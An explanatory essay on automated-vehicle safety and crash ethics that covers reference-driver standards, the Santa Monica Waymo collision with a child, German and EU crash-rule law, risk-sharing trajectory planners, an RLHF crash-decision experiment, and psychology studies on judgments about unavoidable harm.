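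Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard. Its safety principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The wording covers a driver's character as well as reflexes, so one can also ask how fast a careful driver would have been going before the danger arose.

The US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration counts a truck or bus crash as preventable if a driver with normal judgement and foresight could have foreseen that it might happen and avoided it by steps within the driver's control. Those steps must not have risked causing another kind of mishap. The agency does not treat its decisions as findings of legal fault.

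In version B, the driver could save the pedestrian only by swerving into other people. Read literally, the condition about other mishaps therefore makes the pedestrian's death unpreventable, even though the left swerve would have caused only a broken leg. The UN regulation has a similar qualification, since it requires a system to avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another one. Such tests can classify crashes as preventable or unpreventable, but they can't be used to decide whom a driver should spare.

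### Waymo's reference driver

Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has its own reference driver, a model called NIEON. The name stands for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", meaning a sober driver who is looking at the danger. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), company researchers describe fitting the model to data on how people drive and comparing it with Waymo's system in situations where another road user does something surprising and the car must act urgently.

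The company requires its system to do at least about as well as NIEON across groups of similar situations. It does not require the system to outperform NIEON in every variation, which Kusano and colleagues consider impractical. The groups matter because an overall average could hide poor performance in one kind of conflict, such as conflicts with pedestrians.

NIEON is a demanding standard in two ways. All human drivers look away from the road sometimes, so nobody drives as attentively as the model. The researchers also simulate braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keep the best result, whereas a real driver has to choose one without knowing how it will turn out. If NIEON cannot avoid a crash, a person starting from the same position and speed probably couldn't either, though a person might have been going more slowly.

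| Test | When the comparison starts | Whom it assumes at the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| UN reference driver with fixed reaction times | when a car cutting in has strayed 0.375 m | a driver who begins to brake 1.15 s later |
| NIEON | when another road user's surprising action creates a conflict | a sober driver with eyes on the danger and the best of three manoeuvres |
| US truck and bus test | when a driver could have foreseen the possibility of a crash | a driver with normal judgement and foresight |

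*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) tests Waymo's system and the NIEON model driver in computer reconstructions of real fatal collisions. Each takes the place of the road user who had to respond to someone else's dangerous action. In the 16 cases where a conflict arose, Waymo's system removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and NIEON removed 84%, so Waymo's system left less than half as much risk (7% against 16%). NIEON avoided ten of the collisions, made five less severe, and did neither in one.

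The study also reports a lower risk with Waymo's system than with NIEON in every simulated event. Presumably this refers to the collisions that NIEON didn't avoid, since there is no risk left to reduce when NIEON avoids the crash.

All four authors work for Waymo, which supplied both the system under test and the reference driver and benefits from the result. With only sixteen cases, one different outcome could noticeably shift the percentages. Still, the result is plausible for what it measures, because a computer that never looks away and reacts quickly should do well once a conflict has begun.

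Scanlon and colleagues distinguish staying out of a conflict from responding once in one, and their study deliberately measures only the response. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021), covered both. When the simulated Waymo car replaced the road user who had started the conflict, it avoided every fatal collision without any urgent manoeuvre. When it replaced the other road user, it prevented an estimated 82%. Ordinary good driving therefore prevented a larger share of the collisions in that study than quick reactions did, although replacing the person who caused a crash is bound to help.

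### A child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its preliminary account on 3 March. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of the school and turned left onto 24th Street, heading north.

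The weather was clear and the road dry, and five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and crossed quickly behind a large SUV, a Chevrolet Suburban. The car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

Waymo stated in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. The statement doesn't name the model, but it is probably NIEON. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* links the phrase "peer-reviewed model" to a 2022 Waymo post about benchmarking.

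Five days after the crash, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation. Its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (NHTSA, 2026), mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency wanted to know whether the car had exercised "appropriate caution" near a school during drop-off hours and kept to posted speed limits.

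Waymo's comparison starts when the girl came into view, while NHTSA's question also covers how the car approached before then. The two are compatible, because a car can respond excellently to a danger that it should have approached more slowly.

### What one mile an hour could have changed

A short calculation shows how much the approach speed mattered. When a car brakes at a constant rate a over a distance d, its speed falls from v to w according to

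v² − w² = 2ad.

For the Waymo car, 17² − 6² = 253. A car that started braking at the same point and at the same rate would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been going slower than √253, or about 15.9 mph.

The same formula applies to the attentive human driver. If that driver brakes as hard as the Waymo car, then 17² − 14² = 93, so only 93/253 of the distance, or 37%, is left for braking. The driver covers the other 63% before braking because of a later reaction. At 0.7 g, a guess at hard braking on a dry road, the whole distance is about 3.7 metres and the driver reacts 0.3 seconds later than the car. A driver going more slowly covers less ground during that delay.

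| Speed when the girl appeared | Waymo's car hits her at | The attentive human hits her at |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 19 mph | 25 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 16 mph | 2 mph | 12 mph |
| 15 mph | stops in time | 11 mph |
| 13 mph | stops in time | 6 mph |
| 11 mph | stops in time | stops in time |

Only the figures for 17 mph come from Waymo. The rest illustrate a simplified version of the crash, in which an attentive human approaching at 13 mph hits the girl no harder than the Waymo car did from 17 mph, and one approaching at 11 mph doesn't hit her at all. But at equal speeds the computer always does at least as well as the human, who barely slows down when approaching at the 25 mph limit. Reaction speed, the subject of Waymo's claim, and caution, the subject of NHTSA's question, could therefore both have changed the outcome.

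The calculation ignores swerving and the time brakes take to build up force, and it uses Waymo's two speeds, which are approximate. It also ignores the Waymo car's reaction delay. The car would have travelled less far during that delay at a lower speed, so the table slightly understates the advantage of slowing down.

The largest omission is the girl's own movement. She was crossing from the car's left and was hit by its front right corner, so she had nearly got past. A slightly slower car might have missed her without stopping. A slower car would also have been further back when she stepped out, and she might have noticed it and waited, or she might have run anyway.

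### Was the car speeding?

The crash happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, so at 17 mph the car was well under the limit. But a school zone with a 15 mph limit had ended about 40 feet earlier, and Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car had probably exceeded 15 mph there.

That is possible, but the published figures don't establish it. At 0.7 g, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 12 feet, which leaves roughly 28 feet between the end of the slower zone and the start of braking. A car that left the zone at exactly 15 mph could reach 17 mph in that distance by accelerating gently, at about 0.75 metres per second squared. The car in the crash had recently turned from a stop sign, so it may well have been speeding up.

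Whichever is true, the boundary is a poor test of caution. The risk of a child running out doesn't change much within 40 feet, and in the table a car that stops in time at 15 mph hits her at 17 mph, so a car can obey both limits and still speed up too early.

### How much caution did the street call for?

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars, thinks the Waymo comparison misses the main issue. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (Koopman, 2026), he argues that models like NIEON measure how a vehicle responds once the danger is visible, but don't measure whether it should already have been driving more cautiously. In his view, a child stepping out between vehicles near a school is an ordinary event at dropoff time.

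He makes the same criticism of Zoox, another robotaxi company. On 17 January, one of its cars hit the door of a parked vehicle as the driver opened it, and the company called contact "unavoidable". A careful human driver might have noticed somebody in the parked vehicle and slowed down or moved over. Zoox did not release a video, so it is unclear whether anyone was visible inside.

The American truck test doesn't apply to Waymo's taxis, but it would support Koopman here. A driver with normal foresight could expect children to run across a street near a school at drop-off time, and slowing to 15 mph would have created little risk of another mishap. If the braking calculation is roughly right, the same facts make the crash preventable under that test and unpreventable under NIEON.

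Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports Koopman's further argument that young drivers react faster than old ones, but old drivers have much better safety records. This is good evidence that safety depends on more than reaction time, but it doesn't show how fast a careful driver would have gone on 24th Street. Koopman also suggests that such a driver might have taken another route, but that would have been little help to a passenger going to the school.

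Waymo's defenders can fairly reply that the car was driving 8 mph under the limit, unlike the robot in Koopman's essay, which drives at the posted speed until it sees a collision coming. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco told KQED that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster car would have caused a much worse collision. Waymo may have a strong case if the standard is typical human driving, but regulators write "careful" into their standards because typical driving isn't good enough. It also matters why the car was doing 17 mph. It may have been driving slowly because of the children, or it may not have finished accelerating after the turn.

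Accounts of the street differ in a way that affects what a driver could have foreseen. Waymo said the girl came from behind a tall SUV, which NHTSA described as double-parked. The NTSB, working from video, describes vehicles queuing at a stop sign. Drivers can expect children to climb out of double-parked cars outside a school, but may expect it less from a moving queue. According to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*, police said the girl crossed outside an available crosswalk and away from the crossing guard on duty. That could matter for legal fault, but children often cross in the wrong place, which is why drivers slow down near schools.

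Anyone who moves the starting point back has to stop somewhere, since the car could have prevented the crash by staying in its depot. As with the skipped brake inspection, an earlier choice counts only if it breached a duty. Foreseeability gives a workable limit, because it requires extra care only where there are signs of danger. The burden of that care matters too. Driving the last block past a school at 11 mph instead of 17 adds a few seconds to a trip, but driving at 11 mph past every parked car in a city would make the service nearly useless.

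### What the investigators have found

By September 2026 the NTSB had not determined a probable cause. In its preliminary account, the agency gave the car's speed and path but did not say whether 17 mph was too fast.

NHTSA asked Waymo how it maps school zones and determines their speed limits, how its cars detect children and groups of children, and how often each car has driven through a school zone. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the questions but not the answers. The agency also requested video starting at least 30 seconds before contact. At a steady 17 mph, a car covers nearly 230 metres in that time, so the recording should show the turn, the queue and any children on the pavement well before the girl stepped out.

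Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser who now runs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged. If the car's cameras captured her getting out of the vehicle or moving behind it, the comparison with an attentive human should start then, not when she entered the road. Even an extra half-second of warning would exceed the 0.3 seconds separating the two drivers in the calculation above.

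In October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break speed limits in active school zones (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, NHTSA, 2026). This allegation will be easier to settle than one that depends on how a careful driver would have behaved, because an investigator can compare the recorded speed with the posted limit.

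## What must an automated vehicle do once a crash cannot be prevented?

A car that can no longer avoid every collision can often still affect which one happens and how severe it is. In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who cannot stop in time but can still steer, with people ahead, to the left and to the right. Kohler was certain that the law should not punish the driver for the resulting death. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, warns against simply applying this answer to automated cars. Kohler was judging one person after an emergency, whereas whoever writes the rules for an automated car decides in advance whom it will endanger in a great many emergencies.

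### An early case for crash rules

Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, knew of no earlier published research on how a highly automated car should crash. Goodall argued that better sensors would not make such research unnecessary, because some crashes would still be unavoidable. In one example, a car is waiting at a traffic light, with queued vehicles on every side, when a distracted lorry driver approaches from behind. Even if the car had perfect information and reacted almost instantly, it could not get out of the way.

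Handing control to a human would rarely help, because the person would seldom have time to respond. American road-design guidance allows drivers travelling at 100 km/h about 7 to 14 seconds, or 200 to 400 metres, to take in an unusual situation and respond. In most emergencies the computer will still be driving when the car crashes, following instructions that someone wrote months or years earlier.

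In Goodall's main example, a bus on a two-lane bridge suddenly veers into an automated car's path. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash for its own occupants. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash for both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past, which avoids a crash if the bus swings back but otherwise causes a severe one. Goodall suggested comparing the paths by expected harm. If a moderate crash counts as 5 and a severe one as 10, squeezing past is better than hitting the bus only if the bus is more than 50% likely to swing back. It is hard to choose these values and to decide whether they should change if the bus is empty.

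Goodall also considered Asimov's laws. Taken literally, the ban on injuring people would forbid a car to brake suddenly, even to avoid a collision, because the passengers could get whiplash. It would also forbid failing to brake, because the collision could injure people.

### What the law requires

*Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a report to Germany's transport minister, sets out twenty rules. Under rule 5, manufacturers should design cars so that critical situations do not arise. The rules on crashes apply only to hazards that remain unavoidable despite every technical precaution.

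Rule 7 requires the car to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. The members knew the rule could go wrong, since damaging a road tanker could cause an oil spill. They adopted it anyway because they preferred a rule that works in most cases to one that no car could yet follow.

Under Rule 8, choices between one human life and another cannot be standardized, nor can they be programmed in an ethically unquestionable way. Rule 9 forbids any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids "offsetting" victims against one another, but allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries. Under the same rule, people who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who do not.

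To reconcile the ban on offsetting with the permission to reduce injuries, the Ethics Commission compares crash software to compulsory vaccination. A vaccine may harm a few people, but vaccination is in everybody's interest before anyone knows who they are. Software that minimizes casualties could be justified similarly if it lowers every road user's risk equally. But as in the hijacked-aircraft judgment, nobody may sacrifice an identified innocent person to save others.

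This distinction is hard to maintain on the road. To follow a general instruction to hit as few people as possible, a car must sometimes steer at a particular person its sensors have already detected. The members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and it cannot save them all, so they asked for further research.

Section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act made part of this binding. Its wording comes from a government bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), which became law almost unchanged in July 2021, according to Kirchmair. A driverless car must have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

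- (a) It aims to avoid and reduce damage.
- (b) If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, it takes their importance into account and gives human life the highest priority.
- (c) If danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, it does not weight people by personal characteristics.

Clauses (b) and (c) both use the German word *alternativ*, meaning that the car must bring about one harm or the other, so they cover dilemmas but not an unavoidable harm such as the passenger's bruise in the car without brakes.

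In version B of that example, the left swerve breaks a cyclist's leg and every other plan kills somebody. Life and bodily health are different interests, so clause (b) favours the left swerve. If the car must instead hit either two people ahead or one person to the side, life is at stake either way, so clause (b) doesn't settle the choice. Clause (c) doesn't either, because the size of a group is not a personal characteristic. The general aim of reducing damage supports steering at the one person. But the German federal government wrote in its reasons for the bill that any rule for dilemmas must respect the constitutional guarantees of human dignity and life. The act does not repeat the bans on offsetting victims and on sacrificing uninvolved people, either of which would have counted against steering at the one person.

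Clause (c) is also narrower than rule 9 because it covers only danger to life. Read literally, it would let a car break an older person's leg to spare a younger person's, although other laws against discrimination might prevent this.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. The driving system must brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions, and must not weight people by personal characteristics when it cannot avoid endangering one life or another. Unlike section 1e, the regulation also forbids ranking the protection of people outside the vehicle below that of people inside it. The system should also consider how vulnerable road users are. Pedestrians clearly count as vulnerable because they have no vehicle around them, but it is less clear whether an old person's frailty counts, since age is a personal characteristic.

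| | Ethics Commission, rules 7 to 9 | Section 1e | EU Regulation 2022/1426 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the rule applies | a hazard is unavoidable despite every precaution | harm to one interest or another is unavoidable | a collision threatens, or danger to one life or another is unavoidable |
| What takes priority | people over animals and property | human life, then other interests by importance | people outside the car rank no lower than people inside |
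| What may not count | age, gender, physical or mental constitution | personal characteristics, if lives are in danger | personal characteristics, if lives are in danger |
| What remains open | saving the greater number among people already in danger | numbers of people; passengers against outsiders | numbers of people; how much vulnerability counts |

### A planner that shares out risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned principles like these into software that chooses a car's path. It repeats four steps:

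1. Generate many possible trajectories and estimate the risk that each one poses to every road user.
2. Sort the trajectories into four levels of validity. One that exceeds a "maximum acceptable risk" drops to a lower level, which the planner may use only if the higher levels are empty.
3. Calculate a cost for each trajectory in the best level available.
4. Follow the cheapest trajectory for one time step, then start again.

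Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. A neural network predicts where other road users are likely to go, which gives the probability. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and represents the chance of a serious injury, estimated from American crash records. It depends mainly on how much the collision changes a road user's speed. If A and B have masses m and speeds v, and α is the angle between their directions, the change for A is

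Δv_A = m_B/(m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α).

When a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 36 km/h hits a standing 75-kilogram pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 34 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h. The model uses separate estimates for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. It excludes property damage, age and gender. The probabilities of hitting the same person at successive moments overlap, so the planner uses the highest risk along the trajectory instead of the sum.

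While a valid trajectory exists, the cost includes comfort and travel time as well as risk. Otherwise only risk counts. The risk cost combines four principles:

- the average risk to all road users;
- the average difference in risk between any two of them;
- the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely;
- a discount for risks that road users are themselves responsible for, for example because they broke a traffic rule.

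The second principle can change the planner's choice. In the invented example below, the worst possible harm is the same on every path and nobody is responsible for the danger. The last column is the sum of the average and the difference, because the researchers gave the principles equal weights in their tests.

| Path | Passenger's risk | Pedestrian's risk | Average | Difference | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
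| Keep right | 0 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| Keep left | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Brake late | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

The planner ranks keeping left best, although keeping right has the lower average risk. The principle is meant to have this effect, because keeping left shifts some of the pedestrian's risk to the passenger. But the planner also ranks braking late above keeping right, although braking late endangers the passenger and does nothing for the pedestrian. Philosophers call this problem "levelling down", in which a rule that values equality for its own sake can favour making one person worse off without making anyone better off.

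The discount for responsibility has a different fault, at least as the article prints it. The formula averages the risks but not the discounts. With four road users, each person's risk counts for a quarter in the average. If one of them is 30% responsible for the danger, the formula subtracts 0.3 times that person's risk, which is more than the quarter it added, so endangering them further lowers this part of the cost. Geisslinger and colleagues wanted to rule this out, and averaging the discounts too would do so.

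Researchers tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from the United States, Europe and China, some recorded on real roads and others constructed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimizes only its own car's risk, and a standard planner, which ignores risk. Most risks were close to zero, so they looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish planners both reduced risk for everyone. Their own cars faced about the same risk, but the ethical planner greatly reduced the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the people in the car, because a collision hurts them more.

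The crashes that occurred in the simulations mostly fitted this pattern. For pedestrians and cyclists, however, the ethical and selfish planners caused similar total harm, so the evidence that the ethical planner prevents injuries to them is weaker than the evidence that it lowers their estimated risk. There were also few crashes to compare. The researchers left out the responsibility principle because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the simulations could not reveal that principle's fault.

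Geisslinger and colleagues left the weights and the maximum acceptable risk to public debate and planned to survey road users about them. Some later planners measure harm in less detail. For example, the ranked planner that Halder and colleagues tested in 2026 treated all collisions as equally bad.

### Whom may the car endanger?

A planner that minimizes total harm would keep only the average from this cost function. Kirchmair defends harm reduction on legal grounds, arguing that the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to protect life and that this duty may extend to weighing lives against each other. Another argument, drawn from vaccination, is that people who don't know which group they will be in have reason to want the larger group spared.

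The weakness of that argument is that it requires everyone's risk to fall equally. A car that steers towards the smaller number of people benefits someone who usually walks alone less than someone who usually walks in groups. A car that minimizes injury would also hit a cyclist wearing a helmet instead of one without, if it had to hit one of them, and so would penalize the careful cyclist. A defender can reply that almost everyone is sometimes alone and sometimes in company, which answers the objection about group size but not the one about helmets.

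Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford University, and colleagues start instead from the duty of care that drivers owe everyone around them. If another road user breaks this duty and creates a conflict, the automated car must do what it can to prevent or soften the collision without breaking its own duty to anyone outside the conflict. This rule protects people who have done nothing wrong from other people's emergencies, and it gives programmers a standard that courts already use. It also fits the view of Judith Jarvis Thomson, who made the tram example famous but eventually concluded that a bystander may not divert the tram.

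In version B, this approach seems to protect the cyclist's leg and let the pedestrian die. But the car's brakes have failed, so neither person created the conflict and the car owes both of them care. The approach works best when one road user has clearly caused the danger, and somebody still has to compare the harms when the car has caused it.

The case for sharing risk is strongest before a crash is certain. When a car passes a cyclist while a lorry approaches, its position in the lane determines how the risk is divided. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that buyers prefer cars that protect their occupants above all else. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to shift risk onto pedestrians unless a rule stops them. Besides levelling down, the problem with sharing risk is that a collision cannot be shared the way a risk can. If the car is certain to hit one of two people and would injure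 either equally, the two options score the same under every principle, unless one person is more responsible for the danger.

The simplest proposal is to brake and stay in lane. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, argues that this should be the default because swerving adds dangers that a car cannot reliably estimate. Other road users, including some the car hasn't detected, may react unpredictably. A car that leaves the road may lose its grip, roll over or hit something else. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz, which could benefit from an easy rule to follow, but the point about uncertainty holds regardless.

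A strict rule against swerving would still cause avoidable harm, and the amount would depend on the car's speed. Suppose a car can brake at 7 metres per second squared or accelerate sideways at 5, and must move two metres sideways to clear an obstacle.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to move two metres sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 5 m | 7 m |
| 100 km/h | 55 m | 25 m |

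On a residential street the car should brake, but on a motorway it can avoid an obstacle 40 metres away only by swerving. Hölzer explains that UN Regulation 157 allows the car to swerve if this is at least as safe for everyone as braking, doesn't cause a collision with another road user in its path, and doesn't force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard.

These exceptions would allow a swerve into an empty lane but not into version B's cyclist, because that swerve causes another collision. Section 1e favours the swerve because life has priority over a leg. Hölzer thinks both laws aim to reduce harm, and notes that section 1e can support swerving only if the result is sufficiently foreseeable. In practice, this condition means the two laws will lead to the same action most of the time. They lead to different actions when the car can predict with near certainty that swerving will cause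 an injury instead of a death, and there the German priority for life seems better.

### Training a car on human preferences

In *The Ethical Decision Head* (August 2026), Mbrice, Ali and colleagues tried to train a program to make crash decisions through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of actions, a "reward model" learns to predict which they prefer, and the program learns to choose actions that the reward model scores highly. The study used 200 written scenarios in which braking was not enough and the program could stay on course, swerve left or swerve right.

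The researchers defined the correct answers beforehand. The utilitarian answer was the action that hurt the fewest pedestrians, which meant staying on course in 60 scenarios, swerving left in 100 and swerving right in 40. The "Kantian" answer was always to stay on course. They used 160 scenarios for training and the other 40 for testing.

With human feedback, the utilitarian program answered 17 of the 40 test scenarios correctly (42.5%). It never swerved left, although always swerving left would have been correct in half of the full set. When the researchers removed the human feedback and rewarded the program directly, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. The Kantian program reliably learned its answer, but that answer never changed, so the result shows only that the training software worked.

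Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the people giving feedback preferred self-sacrifice or inaction to redirecting harm, and that the program learned this preference, but the results don't establish this. A preference for inaction would count against swerving right as much as swerving left, yet the program stopped swerving in only one direction. A simpler explanation, suggested by the researchers' own training curves, is that the reward model overfitted to noise in the feedback.

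That feedback came from two people at a college, and the researchers acknowledge that their finding may apply only to those two. The 42.5% and 90.3% figures are also not directly comparable. On 40 scenarios, the possible scores closest to 90.3% are 90% and 92.5%, so 90.3% must come from some other measurement, and it is a peak rather than a final result.

The Kantian policy is also a poor test of Kant's ethics. In version A, which adds a harmless sandbank, a policy of always staying on course would kill the pedestrian needlessly. The researchers' formula for an optional Kantian penalty is more sensible because it penalizes only swerves that hit someone, but the penalty is off by default.

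Even if this experiment succeeded, it would show only that a program can learn what its raters prefer. The Ethics Commission would still forbid a car to act on some preferences, such as a preference for saving the young, no matter how many people held them.

### Are such crashes too rare or too uncertain to plan for?

Crashes in which a car must choose between victims are rare. In the 2009 US figures that Goodall uses, a vehicle was in a fatal crash about once every 65 million miles, but these crashes still involved 45,435 vehicles. If only one in a thousand of those vehicles had faced a choice between victims, there would have been about 45 such choices that year in the United States alone.

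*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews existing methods for handling rare events such as sensor failures, sudden lane changes and people hidden behind obstacles. Some methods switch to a fallback plan once the car detects the problem. Others prepare several plans in advance and keep the car on a path from which it can still follow any of them. The second approach can prevent dilemmas as well as respond to them, because a car that might have to brake for a hidden pedestrian can leave enough room to do so.

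A manufacturer that writes no crash rule still makes a choice, because an ordinary planner may then pick the car's trajectory based on comfort or travel time.

Rarity creates a problem for crash rules that the objection usually leaves out. Suppose a car faces an unavoidable crash once every ten million miles but falsely detects one every million miles. Ten out of eleven uses of its crash rule would then be mistakes. Braking for a danger that isn't there is usually a nuisance, although a following car may run into the back, but swerving into a cyclist to avoid a pedestrian who isn't there could kill the cyclist. The car should therefore require much stronger evidence before it swerves into someone than before it brakes.

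Uncertainty also limits how detailed a rule can usefully be. According to Hölzer, current systems cannot reliably recognize age, gender or social status, and cannot always tell how many people are in front of them. A ranking that depends on counting people may therefore fail even if everyone accepts it. The bans on using personal traits change little for manufacturers, since the cars couldn't use those traits reliably anyway. But the bans don't guarantee equal treatment. Children are harder for sensors to detect because they are smaller, so a car can endanger them more than adults even if no rule mentions age.

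## Do people and language models judge unavoidable harm more leniently?

People who argue about killing someone who is about to die anyway often appeal to what most people would accept. Psychologists have tested this with stories in which killing one person saves several others, varying whether the victim would otherwise have lived. People approve of the killing more often when the victim was going to die anyway, but the difference is moderate and many still object. There is less evidence about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some models from 2023 showed the same leniency, while tests from 2026 have mostly covered other reasons why a model lets people come to harm.

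### Stories about doomed victims

Moore, Clark and Kane (2008), in *Who Shalt Not Kill?*, asked people to judge in 24 dilemmas how morally appropriate it would be to kill one person to save others. Their answers depended on how directly the killer acts, whether the killing also saves the killer, whether the victim would die anyway and whether the killer intends the death.

In one of the stories, three children have been freezing in a lake, and a rower now has two of them on board. One of the two is so heavy that the boat will sink if he stays, and then all three will die. The rower can throw him out and rescue the third child, but the heavy child will die either way. In another story, the crew in the upper part of a submarine are running out of air. Opening a hatch would let oxygen in from below, but it would crush an unconscious colleague who has enough air where he is and could live if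 the hatch stays shut.

*In defense of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research* (Moore, Lee and colleagues, 2011) tested the same dilemmas on 35 students at Princeton and, in Chinese, on 41 students in Hong Kong. Each story had one version with a direct killing, such as shoving the hatch open, and one with an indirect killing, such as releasing the hatch with a switch. Each student saw only one version of a story and judged the killing "morally appropriate" or "morally inappropriate". The table shows how often they approved, averaged over stories in which the killing also saves the killer and stories in which it saves only others.

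| Students and type of killing | Victim would have died anyway | Victim would have lived | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, direct | 64% | 45.5% | 18.5 points |
| United States, indirect | 73.5% | 56% | 17.5 points |
| Hong Kong, direct | 50% | 37% | 13 points |
| Hong Kong, indirect | 61.5% | 50.5% | 11 points |

Both groups were more lenient when the victim would have died anyway. The effect looked smaller in Hong Kong, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Whether the killing was direct or indirect made little difference, though the stories don't always compare two killings. In the indirect version of the lake story, the rower leaves a child in the water, which is a failure to rescue.

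In *Moral judgment reloaded*, Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014) revised the dilemmas to remove differences that might have distorted earlier results. In one version of a story about a nuclear power plant, for example, the man to be sacrificed was a foreman whose plant was suspected of ignoring safety requirements, so readers might have thought he deserved it. The revised set has 23 stories, each in a direct and an indirect version. In one, a helicopter is losing height and will crash with everyone on board unless the rescuer throws out a patient.

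Forty-three Spanish students said whether they would carry out each killing, on a scale from 1 ("No, I don't do it") to 7 ("Yes, I do it"). The differences below are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Type of killing | Victim would have died anyway | Victim would have lived | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.63 | 4.15 | 0.48 |
| Direct | 4.25 | 3.89 | 0.36 |
| Indirect | 5.02 | 4.42 | 0.60 |
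| Death is a side effect | 4.69 | 4.41 | 0.28 |
| Death is a means of saving the others | 4.58 | 3.89 | 0.68 |

The average shift was modest, at half a point on a seven-point scale, but very consistent across students, with a standardized effect size of 0.79 (0.5 already counts as large). Directness shifted the average answer more, by 0.65 points, but slightly less consistently. Unlike Moore and colleagues' students, the Spanish students were less lenient about doomed victims when the killing was direct.

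The last two rows matter more for choosing a rule. When the victim would otherwise have lived, the students were clearly more reluctant to use the death as a means than to cause it as a side effect. When the victim was doomed, this reluctance shrank to about a tenth of a point, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Similarly, in five experiments on harm used as a means, Huebner, Hauser and Pettit (2011), in *How the Source, Inevitability and Means of Bringing About Harm Interact*, found that people judged such harm more permissible if it left the victim no worse off than they would otherwise have been. Even then, people judged it less permissible if it required direct physical contact.

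Christensen and colleagues also asked 62 other students how emotionally arousing they found each story. Direct killings and threats to the reader's own life made the stories more arousing, but whether the victim would have died anyway made no detectable difference. People's greater leniency when the victim is doomed is therefore probably not just a result of those stories upsetting them less.

### What else could explain the leniency?

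In both sets of dilemmas, whether the victim would have died anyway varies between stories rather than between versions of the same story. The lake and submarine stories also differ in many other ways, including the age of the victims and whether the reader is in danger. To check whether a few unusual stories produced the effect of inevitability, Moore and colleagues ran an analysis with stories instead of participants as the cases, and the effect remained.

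In most of the doomed-victim stories, the victim shares a danger with the others, and this check can't rule out that sharing it affects people's judgments. Christensen and colleagues count a death as inevitable if the victim would die alongside the others when nobody acts. The patient in the helicopter is in the same danger as everyone else on board, while the man on the side track of a tramline was never in danger. People may think it fair to ask those who share a danger to share the harm, whether or not each of them is doomed. An experimenter could separate the effect of being doomed from the effect of sharing a danger by using a victim who faces a separate danger, such as the man on the collapsing footbridge.

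"Inevitable" is also a weaker condition here than "unavoidable" in planning, because the psychologists compare the killing only with doing nothing. The two conditions are equivalent if the rescuer has no other options. But if the helicopter carries several patients, the rescuer could save any one of them by throwing out another, so each patient's death is avoidable. A participant who notices this may object to the choice of victim while accepting that someone has to be thrown out.

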